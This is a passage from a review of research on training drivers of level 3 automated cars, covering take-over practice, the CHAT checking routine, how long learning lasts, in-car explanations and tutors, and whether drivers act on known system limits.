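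Feedback may explain why Merriman's course worked, but it has not always helped. The BMW tutorial in *User Education in Automated Driving* showed people the consequences of their wrong answers, yet was not clearly better than a four-page manual. In the AAA Foundation's experiment on driver assistance, correcting drivers' answers to a knowledge test raised their scores but did not improve their decisions in the simulator. Both gave feedback on facts or on operating the controls, whereas Merriman's course gave it on road scenes. Feedback may be most useful when it concerns the judgement the driver will later have to make.

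The evidence that practice helps is strongest for taking control of the car. People who had practised took over faster than those who had watched a video or read a manual, and those who had practised with a wheel steered more steadily than those who had used a gamepad. Untrained drivers caught up after one or two take-over requests, which is consistent with a benefit from practice because those requests were practice too.

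The evidence on whether practice improves decisions is mixed. Simulator training beat video in the study by Ebnali Harari and colleagues, but in the Polish study e-learning was as good as the simulator in fog. Unlike a video, however, the Polish course let trainees rehearse dangerous situations on the screen. Perhaps drivers improve their decisions by practising the judgement itself, and holding a steering wheel while they do so makes little difference. If so, a carmaker could teach these decisions on a phone and keep simulators for teaching control. This is only a reasonable guess, given so few drivers and, in the Polish study, only one foggy scene.

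Researchers could test quite cheaply whether drivers learn more from video than from text, and whether practising the judgement helps. Half the drivers would learn from text and half from video, with both groups covering the same situations, such as fog, roadworks and worn lane markings. Within each group, some drivers would judge each situation and then learn whether they were right, while the rest would just be given the answer. The final test would use new scenes, half of them within the system's limits. With 128 drivers, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of half a standard deviation from video, and the same chance of detecting a benefit of that size from practice.

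### From the training screen to the road

Some of the advantage of video and simulator training may come from tests that resemble the training. Merriman's course group had answered the same questions about 20 other clips shortly before the test, while the manual group had last seen the questions before training. The practice group in the Polish study trained in the same simulator that the researchers later used to test everyone. Drivers who had read a manual had to apply what they had read in an unfamiliar simulator.

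People train in simulators because a simulator is more like a car than a page of text is, so this resemblance isn't necessarily a flaw. It becomes misleading when the training and the test share something that real driving lacks. On the road, nobody stops the scene after 30 seconds to ask whether the conditions are suitable, and take-over requests are less frequent than in an experiment. Ebnali and colleagues noticed that their participants had evidently come to expect some failures, even though the order of events was random.

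The three studies that used level 3 systems had similar results, but they share an author, Mahdi Ebnali, and all came at least partly from the University at Buffalo. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate teams would be.

None of these six experiments observed drivers on a real road after training. Even large programmes tend to rely on what people report. The European project Hi-Drive (2025) trained members of the public to use driver assistance at five sites in Germany, Spain, Slovenia and Belgium, and prepared questionnaires for them to answer before and after the sessions. These can show what people learned or thought of the training, but not whether they later switched a system off in fog.

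Researchers have good reasons to keep testing drivers in simulators. They can't control when fog occurs on a real road, and they shouldn't let a car reach its limits in traffic to find out whether the driver will notice. A Wizard-of-Oz car would avoid part of the problem, because its hidden driver could keep control if the participant failed to respond. Researchers could use one at ordinary motorway exits and roadworks to compare people who had trained by text, video and simulator.

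## What does practising the take-over itself add?

A driver may know that thick fog ends the automated drive and still fumble the take-over, with a laptop on their knees and their feet under the seat. Simulator training usually combines some take-over practice with explanations and examples. A few research teams have concentrated on the take-over itself, by having drivers rehearse the manoeuvre or teaching them a routine of checks to carry out before taking over.

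### Rehearsing a sudden take-over

In *Impact of training and in-vehicle task performance on manual control recovery*, Payre, Cestac and colleagues (2017) compared simple and elaborate training for 113 French drivers in a simulator. They called the car fully automated, but the driver had to take over if it failed, so the driver's job was close to that at level 3. Payre's doctoral thesis, *Conduite complètement automatisée* (2015), includes the same experiment and describes the training in detail.

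The 59 drivers in the simple group switched the automation on, let it drive for about a minute and took over when the car announced the end of the automated zone. The 54 in the elaborate group first read how the system followed the lane markings and what its limits were, answered questions on the text, and watched a short video on switching the system on and taking back control. Their simulator practice also included overtaking, lane markings hidden by leaves, and a take-over at a few seconds' notice.

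Everyone then went on a drive of about 23 minutes. After ten uneventful minutes at 110 km/h, an alarm sounded and a voice announced a system failure. The same thing happened later in a traffic jam, at about 50 km/h. Half the drivers were solving anagrams on paper at the first failure and a paper maze at the second. The table gives the average time from the alarm until the driver pressed a pedal or turned the wheel.

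| | Simple training | Elaborate training |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, doing anagrams | 5.58 s | 4.37 s |
| First failure, no side task | 4.34 s | 3.83 s |
| Second failure, doing a maze | 3.50 s | 3.12 s |
| Second failure, no side task | 2.96 s | 2.57 s |

Overall, the elaborate training saved 0.9 seconds at the first failure, or about 28 metres at 110 km/h, and 0.4 seconds at the second. The benefit looks larger for the drivers doing anagrams, who most resemble level 3 drivers, but that difference could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26). At the second failure, the elaborate group also made fewer uncertain movements between the pedals.

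Some of the time saved may have come from understanding the alarm. After an earlier experiment with the same message, Payre suspected that some participants had taken "system failure" to mean that the simulator had broken down. The elaborate group had heard short-notice take-over requests during training, so they had more reason to interpret the alarm as a request to take over.

At the first failure, drivers who used their hands and feet within a second of each other also took over faster, in 4.3 seconds on average compared with 5.5 for the rest. Drivers holding a clipboard and pen were less likely to do so. Neither group had practised this with their hands full, although level 3 drivers will often be holding something.

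The elaborate group had a text, a video and more practice, so this experiment can't show how much the practice contributed. The earlier experiment, *Fully automated driving* (2016), gave 69 drivers either simple or more elaborate practice. The elaborate practice did not make drivers faster overall. But drivers who trusted the system more were slower to respond in an emergency only after simple practice.

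Hergeth and colleagues (2017) gave drivers a description of take-over requests, a chance to experience one, both, or neither. Familiarity with the requests helped more at the first take-over than at a later one, as in other simulator studies. Trust rose in every group after drivers used the system, and drivers who had no introduction to the requests trusted it most both before and after using it.

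In Payre's experiment, by contrast, the drivers with more training reported more trust. The two results may be compatible, because even the drivers with less training had practised a take-over. Finding out that the car may hand back control probably lowers trust, and learning how the system works may then restore some of it.

### CHAT, a checklist for the last minute

Practice can also teach bad habits. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had drivers commute in a simulated level 3 car for a week. The drivers' steering after a take-over improved over the week, but they also kept using their phones and laptops for longer each day after the car had told them to prepare. They seem to have learned that they could manage with less preparation.

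Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, a report for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity, developed a routine to counter this. They called it CHAT, for "check, assess, take over", and intended it to become as automatic as the "mirror, signal, manoeuvre" that British learners memorise. After a take-over request, the driver should:

1. check themselves (the seat may need to go back to its driving position), then look for hazards and check all the mirrors and the blind spot;
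2. assess the car's position, the road and the traffic, and work out what to do next;
3. take over the steering wheel and pedals.

Drivers learned the routine from a 15-minute narrated slide presentation. The first half covered the levels of automation, what level 3 can and cannot do, and the driver's responsibilities. The second half introduced CHAT and showed a motorway scene from above. Drivers had to decide what they would check if they were in the blue car, and a commentary then pointed out the vehicles ahead, behind and in the blind spot.

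Shaw and colleagues compared 11 drivers who had this training with 13 who spent the same 15 minutes reading a manual modelled on Tesla's. All were experienced drivers and practised one take-over in a short test drive, so both groups had the same physical practice.

The participants brought their own things to do in the car, mostly phones, laptops and reading. After about ten minutes of automated driving on a dual carriageway, the car gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown. They then had to move to the left-hand lane and leave at the next exit. As the 60 seconds began, another car came up close behind and stayed there, visible only in the mirrors.

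| | CHAT | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the notice and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the notice to the first look at the road or mirrors | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time until the last look at the side task | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Noticed the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |

Some of these differences, such as checking the mirrors, show only that drivers did what CHAT told them to do. Noticing the car behind is better evidence, because a driver about to change lanes needs to know about it. Checking the mirror does not guarantee this, since one driver in the manual group looked and still missed the car.

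It is less clear that the CHAT group then drove better. They waited longer between their last mirror check and starting the lane change, about four seconds compared with two, which Shaw and colleagues interpret as caution. But the groups did not differ reliably in how smoothly they accelerated and steered, how well they kept their lane or how close they came to other vehicles. An experiment with 24 people would detect only large differences in such measures. The tailgating car also dropped back as soon as the driver took control, so drivers could not benefit from having noticed it.

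The other limitation is that drivers had 60 seconds to take over. That is realistic for a motorway exit, but in unexpected fog or roadworks they may have only ten. A driver might then take the wheel too late after working through the whole list, or rush and skip the checks. The experiment did not test such urgent requests, and CHAT may need a shorter version for them.

In the University of Nottingham's *Driver training essential to meet demands of automated vehicles of the future* (2020), the researchers caution that a checklist does not replace knowledge, training and practice.

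### Adding four practised take-overs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of practice in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*. Their 48 participants in China were 22 on average, had held a licence for no more than a year and had never used driver assistance. The researchers assigned 16 to each of three groups, with equal numbers of men and women.

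The baseline group received only basic instruction in using the automation. The knowledge and attitude group also discussed recent crashes involving driving automation, and learned about the limits of level 3 and how a demanding side task can slow a take-over. They then watched accident videos and learned who is liable under Chinese law if a driver fails to respond.

The practice group received all of this and then rehearsed the take-over in three steps. First they stopped the side task and scanned the road, then they switched off the automation with the pedals, the wheel or a button, and finally they watched the traffic and chose a manoeuvre. They did this four times in the simulator, and after each attempt they learned how fast and accurate they had been.

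In the test drive, each driver faced four take-over requests, caused by roadworks or dense fog. A voice named the cause and gave them six or ten seconds to take over. Before each request, they were doing a side task on a screen, either arithmetic that they could pause and do at their own pace or a memory task with numbers that appeared at a fixed pace.

Knowledge and attitude training cut reaction time by 0.85 seconds compared with the baseline (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 1.3). Training with practice added cut it by 0.82 seconds, so there is no sign that practice made drivers any faster. The groups were small, however, and practice could have made drivers up to roughly 0.4 seconds faster or slower.

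This is surprising, since practice shortened take-over times in other experiments. One likely reason is that every driver, including those in the baseline group, had already experienced a take-over request in a practice drive before the training, and much of the benefit of practice usually comes from that first encounter. The experiment therefore compared drivers who had one earlier take-over with drivers who had five.

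Practice did seem to help drivers stay near the centre of the lane during the take-over. The practice group was on average 11 centimetres closer to the centre than the baseline group, while the knowledge and attitude group did not differ reliably from the baseline. The evidence is thin, because the published p-value of 0.023 appears to lack the correction for multiple comparisons that Wang and colleagues used for most of their other results. With that correction, it would be about 0.06. They also conclude that the practice group kept its lane better than the knowledge and attitude group, but their results do not show a reliable difference between those two.

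The practice group also found the take-overs less demanding. On a workload scale from 0 to 20, they scored 2.4 points lower than the baseline group and 1.6 points lower than the knowledge and attitude group. Their heart rate rose less than the baseline group's, but the difference was under one beat a minute, which is too little to matter. Trust did not differ reliably between the groups.

Practised drivers also looked around more widely, but only during the arithmetic task, which they could pause, and only before the take-over request. The size of this effect is uncertain because the three published differences between the groups are inconsistent with each other. Compared with the knowledge and attitude group, the practice group spent about eight percentage points less of their time looking at the side task. About five and a half of those points went to the roadside and sky, and only 0.3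 to the mirrors.

### Safer use, or less use?

Wang and colleagues told all their participants that the car was level 3 and that their task was to "supervise and operate" it. The attitude training also warned of the risks of neglecting supervision. Supervision is the driver's job at level 2, so these instructions would have conflicted with a correct understanding of level 3.

Before the take-over requests, the two groups with attitude training spent more of their time looking at the road ahead than the baseline group did, by 11 to 13 percentage points. Drivers who are already looking at the road can react sooner, so these groups' faster reactions may come partly from watching the road beforehand rather than from being better at returning their attention to it.

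The practice group also did less of the side task and looked at it nearly 40% less often than either of the other groups. The published estimates imply that the practice group completed about 36% fewer sums than the baseline group and 45% fewer than the knowledge and attitude group.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a benefit, and it could be one if the car fails without requesting a take-over, because a driver who looks up more often is more likely to notice. They acknowledge that their experiment could not test this, since the car made a request every time. But at level 3, a driver who does less of the side task also gives up some of the system's benefit, in return for protection against a failure that may be very rare.

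Judged by reaction time, practice looks like a poor trade in this experiment. The drivers who had practised did less of the side task but reacted only as fast as the knowledge and attitude group, who completed about as many sums as the baseline group.

Payre's experiment also suggests that drivers can prepare for a take-over without watching the road. During the ten minutes of anagrams, the drivers with elaborate training looked up less often than those with simple training (22 times on average, compared with 50) but still took over sooner. Nobody had told them to monitor the road, which may explain why training made drivers look up less in France and more in China.

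The CHAT training has the same problem as Wang's. It told drivers that they were responsible for the car's actions throughout the journey and should keep track of the traffic and the route. These drivers checked their mirrors about once every 16 seconds while the car was driving, which would make it hard to read a report or follow a film. A level 3 version could teach drivers to make the checks only after the take-over request, when they need them, and drop the advice to keep watching before then. Researchers would then have to test whether drivers still noticed the car behind.

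Practised drivers may have looked up so often because they had received several take-over requests within a short time and expected another. If so, they might look up less often after a few weeks of ordinary driving.

### The decision or its execution?

None of these results shows that practice makes drivers better at deciding whether to take over. In both the Nottingham experiment and Wang's, the car announced every take-over and the driver always had to comply, so neither tested that decision.

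Payre did give drivers a choice. Twice during the test drive, leaves covered the lane markings and the car announced that its reliability was low, without asking the driver to do anything. Most drivers took over both times, and the type of training made no detectable difference. The test favoured the elaborate training, because drivers who received it had read that the system depended on lane markings and had rehearsed this situation. But neither choice was clearly correct, since the car kept driving if the driver did nothing, so the experiment could measure drivers' willingness to take over but not how well they judged whether they needed to.

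The main evidence that practice improves take-over decisions is therefore still the study by Ebnali Harari and colleagues, in which accuracy scores were higher after simulator training. The higher scores might also reflect a greater willingness to take over.

The evidence that practice improves how drivers carry out a take-over is stronger, although it comes mostly from the first one or two take-overs. Practice seems to help drivers respond sooner when they have little experience of take-over requests, and it may help them steer and use the pedals more steadily. With a checking routine, drivers also know more about the traffic around them before they take the wheel.

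Drivers may have failed to improve their decisions because they never practised making them. In Wang's training, they rehearsed what to do after deciding to take over, and the feedback covered how quickly and accurately they did it. Feedback on speed alone could even teach people to take over at the first sign of mist. In a better practice drive, drivers would also practise deciding whether to take over, with some fog that the system can handle and some that it can't, and no take-over request in either case.

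## Does the learning last, and can the car go on teaching?

A driver may learn in June that thick fog ends the automated drive and not see thick fog until November. Most training experiments test drivers within a few hours of the lesson, so they can't show how much of the learning would last that long. In one discouraging early result, DeGuzman and Donmez found that a video on the limits of level 2 systems made people more cautious, but that the extra caution was gone when they questioned them again at least four weeks later.

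Drivers also keep learning from using the car, and they sometimes learn the wrong things. After a summer of trouble-free drives, they may believe that the car can handle everything. The car could counter this by giving reasons for its take-over requests or reminding drivers of its limits.

### Limits that drivers never meet

Adaptive cruise control is a level 1 system, so the driver still steers. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, used it to track how drivers' mental models changed. They split 51 drivers into three groups of 17 and gave each group a different description of the same system. One description was correct, an idealised one left out the system's problems, and the third warned of problems the system did not have. All the drivers then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks.

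Beggiato's doctoral thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, reports what happened to each group:

| Description | Effect of driving on the mental model | Trust and acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Stayed close to the truth | Rose steadily |
| Left out real problems | Drivers added the problems after meeting them | Fell and did not recover |
| Warned of problems that never occurred | The false problems tended to disappear | Started lower, then rose |

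Drivers given a bad description of the system can therefore correct their understanding by using it. But drivers who met its problems unexpectedly lost trust in it, while those who had read about the same problems beforehand did not.

The drivers also did a visual search task throughout. The researchers counted how often they completed it, assuming that drivers who expect trouble will do less of it. The correctly informed drivers did less of the task when a known problem was likely. Drivers given the idealised description did so only after a problem had surprised them once, and drivers given the false warnings had become less wary by the second drive.

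That last group was right to forget, because the problems were not real. But a driver who reads a true warning about a rare condition also sees nothing happen.

A study on real roads suggests that drivers forget true warnings too. In *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC* (Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues, 2015), 15 drivers read the owner's manual and then used adaptive cruise control on the same route ten times in two months. Learning, trust and acceptance levelled off after the fifth drive, or about 185 km and three and a half hours. All three followed the "power law of learning", in which each doubling of practice brings the same proportional gain, so going from one drive to two helps about as much as going from five to ten. But limits the drivers never encountered tended to drop out of their mental models.

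Beggiato and colleagues had no group that read the manual and then did not drive for two months, so we can't tell whether the uneventful drives weakened the drivers' memory of these limits or whether they would have forgotten them anyway. The advice is much the same either way. The researchers recommend periodic reminders of the limits, and the thesis adds that explanations of what the system can do belong mainly in the first few hours of use.

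Level 3 drivers probably have fewer chances to refresh their knowledge than drivers using adaptive cruise control, who watch the road and can see a system limit approaching. A level 3 driver who is reading may notice a limit only when the car issues a take-over request. Someone who uses the system in summer traffic jams could go for months without a request caused by fog.

### Forgetting or catching up?

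In the simulator experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the advantage of fuller briefings shrank over successive requests, probably because the less informed drivers learned from experiencing the requests themselves. *An Educational Human Machine Interface Providing Request-to-Intervene Trigger and Reason Explanation* (Matsuo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) interprets the change as forgetting, but that seems unlikely because all 11 drives together lasted only about half an hour. The difference matters to a carmaker because only drivers who have forgotten something need a reminder.

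Yao's doctoral thesis at the University of Tsukuba, *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), tested retention over a longer period. It also tested whether drivers should spread their practice over several days, which often helps people remember what they learn. The 45 participants played Tetris while a simulated level 3 car drove. Fifteen practised a short routine once a day for three days, in which they calmed down, checked the traffic carefully and then took over smoothly. Another 15 did all three practice sessions on the last of those days, and the remaining 15 did none. Everyone took a driving test on day 1, before any training, and again on days 4 and 11.

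The two schedules did not differ reliably on any measure. But with 15 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, so spreading out the practice may still help.

It is also doubtful that the practice itself helped. Yao concludes that it did, because the trained groups turned the steering wheel less sharply than the untrained group. But that comparison averages all three tests, including the one before training. If the training had worked, the trained groups should have improved more than the untrained group, and there was no reliable sign that they did (p = 0.47). Yao suggests that everyone may have learned from driving the same three scenes in each test, which could have hidden the effect of the training.

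All three groups kept their lane more steadily on day 4 than on day 1, and the improvement remained a week later. So drivers seem to retain what they learn from a few take-overs for at least a week. The experiment did not test whether they also remembered the system's limits.

### A working week at level 3

The University of Nottingham's commuting study shows what drivers learn just by using a level 3 car. In *A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour* (Large, Burnett and colleagues, 2019), 49 people made the same simulated journey on five consecutive days. Each journey took about 30 minutes, and the car drove for about 20 of them. Before a planned take-over, drivers had a minute to prepare, followed by a ten-second request. On the fourth day, bad weather caused an emergency request that gave them only the ten seconds.

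On Monday, the car drifted an average of more than two metres left within seconds of the take-over, far enough to cross into the next lane. By Thursday and Friday, drivers kept it in its lane.

The drivers also looked at the road less, about a third of the time on Monday and under a fifth on Friday, which level 3 allows. Trust rose over the week, and the emergency did not reduce it. This fits the results for adaptive cruise control, because these drivers knew from the start that they might have to take over.

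Drivers rated their understanding of the situation more highly as the week went on, apart from a dip after the emergency, but nobody tested whether they could say when they would have to take over. They may mainly have learned that the car usually drives itself to the end of the dual carriageway and then gives a minute's notice, which would not prepare them for fog.

Some of the drivers had a display that showed the state of the car's sensors in green, amber or red. In the emergency, they were looking at the road with a hand on the wheel 2.1 seconds sooner than the drivers without it. This is a useful gain, but the display was not designed to teach the system's limits. It occasionally turned amber during the week when nothing on the road had changed, so drivers could not have learned from it which conditions cause trouble.

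The car can also prompt drivers to make checks they might forget. When the take-over request began with advice to check for hazards, 36% of drivers looked in the side mirrors during the emergency. Among drivers who saw only an instruction to resume control, 4% looked in the left mirror and none in the right. The advice did not clearly improve their driving afterwards, but a prompt at every take-over does not depend on drivers remembering training from months earlier.

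### Telling drivers why they had to take over

A take-over request is a good opportunity to teach, because the driver has just encountered one of the system's limits. But the request alone doesn't show which limit it was. If the car hands back control in thin fog because of a sharp bend, the driver may blame the fog and wrongly conclude that the system can't drive in it.

In a 2018 experiment that Matsuo and colleagues cite, Körber, Prasch and Bengler explained the reason for a take-over request 14 seconds after it. The 20 participants, out of 40, who received explanations felt more strongly that they understood the system, but the researchers did not test whether their understanding had improved. The explanations did not raise trust or acceptance.

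Drivers can feel informed without being more aware of the situation. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with a take-over request in an online study of 225 people. Participants gave higher ratings when they had the information, but abstract information did not improve their measured awareness of the situation.

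Matsuo and colleagues used a simulated level 3 car to test the understanding of 45 drivers who had never used automated driving. All of them first read in a manual that the system could not handle bends with a radius under 230 metres or visibility below 40 metres. The manual also listed limits that never came up in the simulator, such as icy roads, so that these two would not stand out.

The drivers then went through 13 scenes at 80 km/h. The first nine combined a bend with fog. In some, the bend was too sharp for the system, in others the fog was too thick, and in the rest the system could handle both. Of the other four, two had only a bend and two had only fog, and one scene in each pair was beyond the system's limits. In eight of the 13 scenes, the car issued a take-over request ten seconds before it reached the limit.

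Each group of 15 heard a different message:

- the first group heard only an instruction to take over;
- the second group also heard the cause, as in "Thick fog, take over!";
- the third group heard the cause too, and then a ten-second explanation after they had switched the system back on. For fog, a recorded voice explained that the car has difficulty recognising lanes and other vehicles when visibility is below 40 metres.

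Drivers in the third group switched the system back on an average of 35 seconds after taking over, and the explanation began five seconds after that. It therefore did not distract them from the take-over, and the groups did not differ reliably in how demanding they found the drives.

In the final scene, the car approached a sharp bend in clear weather, and the system switched off at its limit without issuing a take-over request. A driver who then did nothing for about 1.5 seconds would hit the guardrail. Afterwards, the drivers read descriptions of the 13 earlier scenes and answered whether the system could drive in each.

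| | Bare request | Cause named | Cause named and explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median test score, out of 13 | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Took over before the system switched off | 4 of 15 | 5 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Hit the guardrail | 7 of 15 | 6 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The collision counts were read from a bar chart, but testing them gives the published p-value of 0.044 for the difference between the three groups.

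A score of 9 is only one point more than someone would have got by assuming the system could never cope, because the correct answer was "no" for eight of the 13 scenes. The drivers in the first group had read about both limits within the previous two hours, and had then seen for themselves where the car could and could not cope. Even so, many of them seem to have learned little about where the limits lay.

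Naming the cause raised the scores but had no clear effect on how drivers responded to the silent failure. The explanation does seem to have affected their response. The third group differed from the second in early take-overs (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.03), but the difference in collisions is less certain (p ≈ 0.08).

### What the silent failure tested

The drivers in the third group had a lot of help with their answers. They heard each limit explained four times, including the number, and the test then described the fog as above or below 40 metres, so they had to remember the rule but not judge how thick the fog was.

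The bend was also unusually easy to judge because, unlike most limits, it was marked by a road sign giving its curvature. A driver who remembered the figure of 230 metres only had to compare it with the sign.

The drivers had also met the final bend before, with the same radius and in the same clear weather, and the car had asked them to take over that time. Some may have recognised the scene without remembering any rule. This doesn't explain why the groups differed, since all three had seen the bend, but it means we don't know how well the third group would have done in a new place.

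For level 3, the biggest weakness is that the drivers had no side task. They could watch the road and read the signs, which someone working on a laptop would not do. The explanation may have taught them when the system would fail, but it could help only because they were watching the road. All the drivers were between 22 and 28, and older drivers might find it harder to remember two numerical limits.

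The explanations might also have made drivers generally more cautious, though the test scores suggest otherwise. To score 13, a driver had to know that the system could cope with thin fog and gentle bends. Matsuo and colleagues do not report whether the third group also took over unnecessarily in the five scenes that the system could handle, which would help to answer the question.

The paper describes the educational effect as sustained, but the experiment took place in a single visit of about two hours, and drivers heard the last explanation shortly before the silent failure. The results suggest that explanations from the car can teach drivers its limits, but they don't show whether drivers would remember those limits long afterwards.

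### A tutor in the car

A car can also teach before anything goes wrong. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues tested this with a level 2 system in a simulator (*Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, 2020). They had found earlier that written information did not help people judge city scenes. This time, 19 people read a brochure for ten minutes before driving, and another 19 got the same information from a digital tutor while they drove.

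The tutor used a recorded voice and pictures projected on the windscreen. It introduced each function on an empty, straight road. As the driver approached a difficult situation, it mentioned the relevant limit, such as the system being unreliable in heavy fog. It never told the driver whether to take over, but afterwards it commented on what the driver had done. Its messages were shorter in demanding traffic.

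Participants had to use the automation whenever they thought it could cope and turn it off otherwise. The first session had ten scenes. After a ten-minute break, participants drove eight new scenes without the tutor. Two weeks later, 11 people from each group returned and drove those eight again in changed surroundings, also without the tutor. Half the scenes in every session were within the system's limits, so the researchers could count both how often people used the automation when it could not cope and how often they turned it off when it could.

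| Mistake | Brochure | Tutor |
|---|---|---|
| First session: system on when unsafe | 28% | 14% |
| First session: system off when safe | 39% | 35% |
| Two weeks later: system on when unsafe | 14% | 5% |
| Two weeks later: system off when safe | 16% | 34% |

In the first session, the tutor halved how often people relied on the system when they should not have. People with the tutor also took over earlier in three of the five scenes that required it. In fog, they took over about 11 seconds before a possible collision, compared with 3.5 seconds in the brochure group. But the tutor had just reminded them about fog, so this is evidence that timely reminders work. Only the later sessions can show what people had learned.

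In the second session, after two weeks, the groups did not differ reliably, with 26 mistakes in the tutor group and 32 in the brochure group. In a signal detection analysis of each group's combined decisions, sensitivity (d′) was about 2.1 for both, so the tutor group was no better at telling safe scenes from unsafe ones. Response bias (c) was about −0.6 for the tutor group and −0.05 for the brochure group, so the tutor's lasting effect seems to have been a greater readiness to take over.

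This is weak evidence, because each group had only 11 people and each person made only eight decisions. The difference in unnecessary take-overs was borderline (p = 0.049), and that calculation treats decisions by the same person as independent. Still, the pattern resembles the short-lived effect of DeGuzman and Donmez's video about limits.

In one scene, some participants understood a real limit of the system but applied it too widely, and took over when they didn't need to. In the first session, they had met a crossroads where houses blocked the car's view of traffic from the right, and the system could not cope. Later, they came to a crossroads with priority signs, which the system could handle. In the second session, 20 of the 38 participants had the automation off there, and several explained that the buildings stood too close to the junction and might block the cameras.

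Boelhouwer and colleagues intend the tutor to keep teaching the driver over a long period, introducing a new function only after, say, 500 km of safe driving with the last one. It would also mention rare situations when the driver is in a similar but more common one, to keep the driver's mental model up to date. This could help with limits that drivers never meet. Long-term tutoring is the most promising part of the idea, but the experiment did not test it. The tutor stopped after an hour, and a researcher triggered its feedback by hand.

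### When should a level 3 car speak?

An in-car tutor would need different timing at level 3 than at level 2. A level 2 driver is watching the road and can connect a spoken comment with what is ahead, but a level 3 driver may be on the phone or absorbed in a film. Spoken explanations about fog every few minutes would take away much of the system's benefit.

Two moments seem suitable, one just after a take-over, when the driver switches the system back on, as in the experiment by Matsuo and colleagues, and the other at the start of a journey, when the driver switches it on. Only the second lets the car describe limits that the driver has not met, and it is also when the driver must decide whether to use the system at all.

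The car can explain a take-over request because it has detected the cause, but if it misses a problem and fails silently, it cannot explain the failure at the time. In Matsuo's experiment, drivers could apply what they had learned to a silent failure only because the car had correctly detected the same kind of bend earlier. For conditions that the car often misses, drivers would need a general warning from the manufacturer.

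The car could record the requests it has issued and use that record to choose its reminders. A driver who took over at roadworks last week probably doesn't need a reminder about them, but may need one about fog. This idea follows from the research on adaptive cruise control, although none of these studies tested it at level 3.

More reminders are not necessarily better. Beggiato's thesis concludes that more information is better in the long run, but the evidence is mainly about trust and acceptance. Drivers in Zhou's experiment did no better with a full list of take-over situations than with a few examples. The tutor may have left people too ready to turn the system off, so reminders should also cover what the system can handle. For instance, the car might display a message that it can drive in thin mist but not in dense fog.

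## Do drivers who know the limits act on them?

To prevent a crash, a lesson about fog first has to correct the driver's mental model of the system. A better model should then bring the driver's trust closer to what the system can do, and trust affects how much attention the driver gives to the road and the instruments. Knowledge and attention then shape the take-over decision. Ideally, a driver who has learned that thick fog blinds the sensors trusts the car less in fog, looks up when the light outside turns grey and takes the wheel.

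Drivers can also skip steps in this chain. Someone who has practised many take-overs may respond quickly to a request out of habit, whatever they believe about the sensors. The full chain matters most when the car makes no request, because drivers must then rely only on what they see and believe.

Most training experiments vary the lesson and measure only one or two of the later steps, such as understanding, trust, attention or the take-over decision. The AAA Foundation's experiment on driver assistance measured knowledge and decisions, and the group whose knowledge rose most made no better decisions than the others. Wang and colleagues measured trust, glances and reactions, and found that training changed glances and reactions but left trust much the same. Matsuo and colleagues measured understanding and a take-over decision, but not trust or attention.

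### Better test scores, earlier take-overs

Matsuo's experiment provides the most direct evidence on whether drivers who know a level 3 system's limits act on them. Across all 45 drivers, those who scored higher on the test of the system's limits tended to take over earlier in the silent failure. The rank correlation was 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the rankings match exactly. The 95% confidence interval was 0.06 to 0.58, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or almost absent. If the relationship were linear with a correlation of 0.35, each extra correct answer would go with a take-over about 0.3 seconds earlier.

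Matsuo and colleagues warn that this does not show a causal link, because they did not measure driving skill or trust. An attentive driver, for instance, might both learn the limits better and notice the bend sooner. The drivers also took the test after the silent failure, so the failure could have influenced their answers.

The correlation is also problematic because it pools three groups that had heard different messages. The group that heard full explanations had the highest scores and took over earliest, so the whole sample would show a correlation even if, within each group, drivers who understood more took over no sooner than the rest.

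As a rough estimate from the published group comparisons, differences between the groups seem to account for about 0.28 of the 0.35 correlation. That would leave a correlation of only about 0.1 among drivers who had heard the same message, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few drivers. The relationship may be stronger than the test could show, though, because at least half of the third group got full marks and the test could not distinguish between them.

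Because the researchers assigned drivers to groups at random, the explanations probably caused the earlier take-overs, though not necessarily by improving drivers' understanding. Testing the drivers before the failure, and tracking their eyes as they approached the bend, would help show how the explanations worked.

### Knowing the rule and sleeping anyway

The rule that a level 3 driver must stay awake is much simpler than a limit on using the system in fog or on bends. Most drivers in a German simulator experiment knew the rule, but more than half said they might sleep anyway.

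In *Misuse or abuse of automation?*, Wörle and Metz report that 14 of 30 drivers using a level 3 system fell asleep at least once, according to recordings of brain activity. The researchers had not expected anyone in the level 3 group to sleep. The instructions quoted German law, which lets drivers turn their attention away from the traffic as long as they stay alert enough to take over. Each driver completed six drives of 30 to 90 minutes, and take-over requests gave them 15 seconds to respond. Two of the drives were deliberately dull, and one of those started at 6 a.m. after no more than four hours' sleep.

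After the first drive, the drivers said how often they would sleep if their own car had the system. Thirteen chose "never" and 17 chose something else, even if only "very infrequently". The table compares the two groups. The percentages are medians, and one driver's answer is missing from each of the first two rows.

| | Would never sleep | Might sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Knew after the first drive that sleep was not allowed | 11 of 12 | 11 of 17 |
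| Knew after the sixth drive | 13 of 13 | 11 of 16 |
| Slept during a dull drive | 2 of 13 | 12 of 17 |
| Time looking at the road, first drive | 34% | 19% |
| Time looking at the road, sixth drive | 20% | 11% |
| Time on side tasks, first drive | 62% | 89% |
| Time on side tasks, sixth drive | 87% | 93% |

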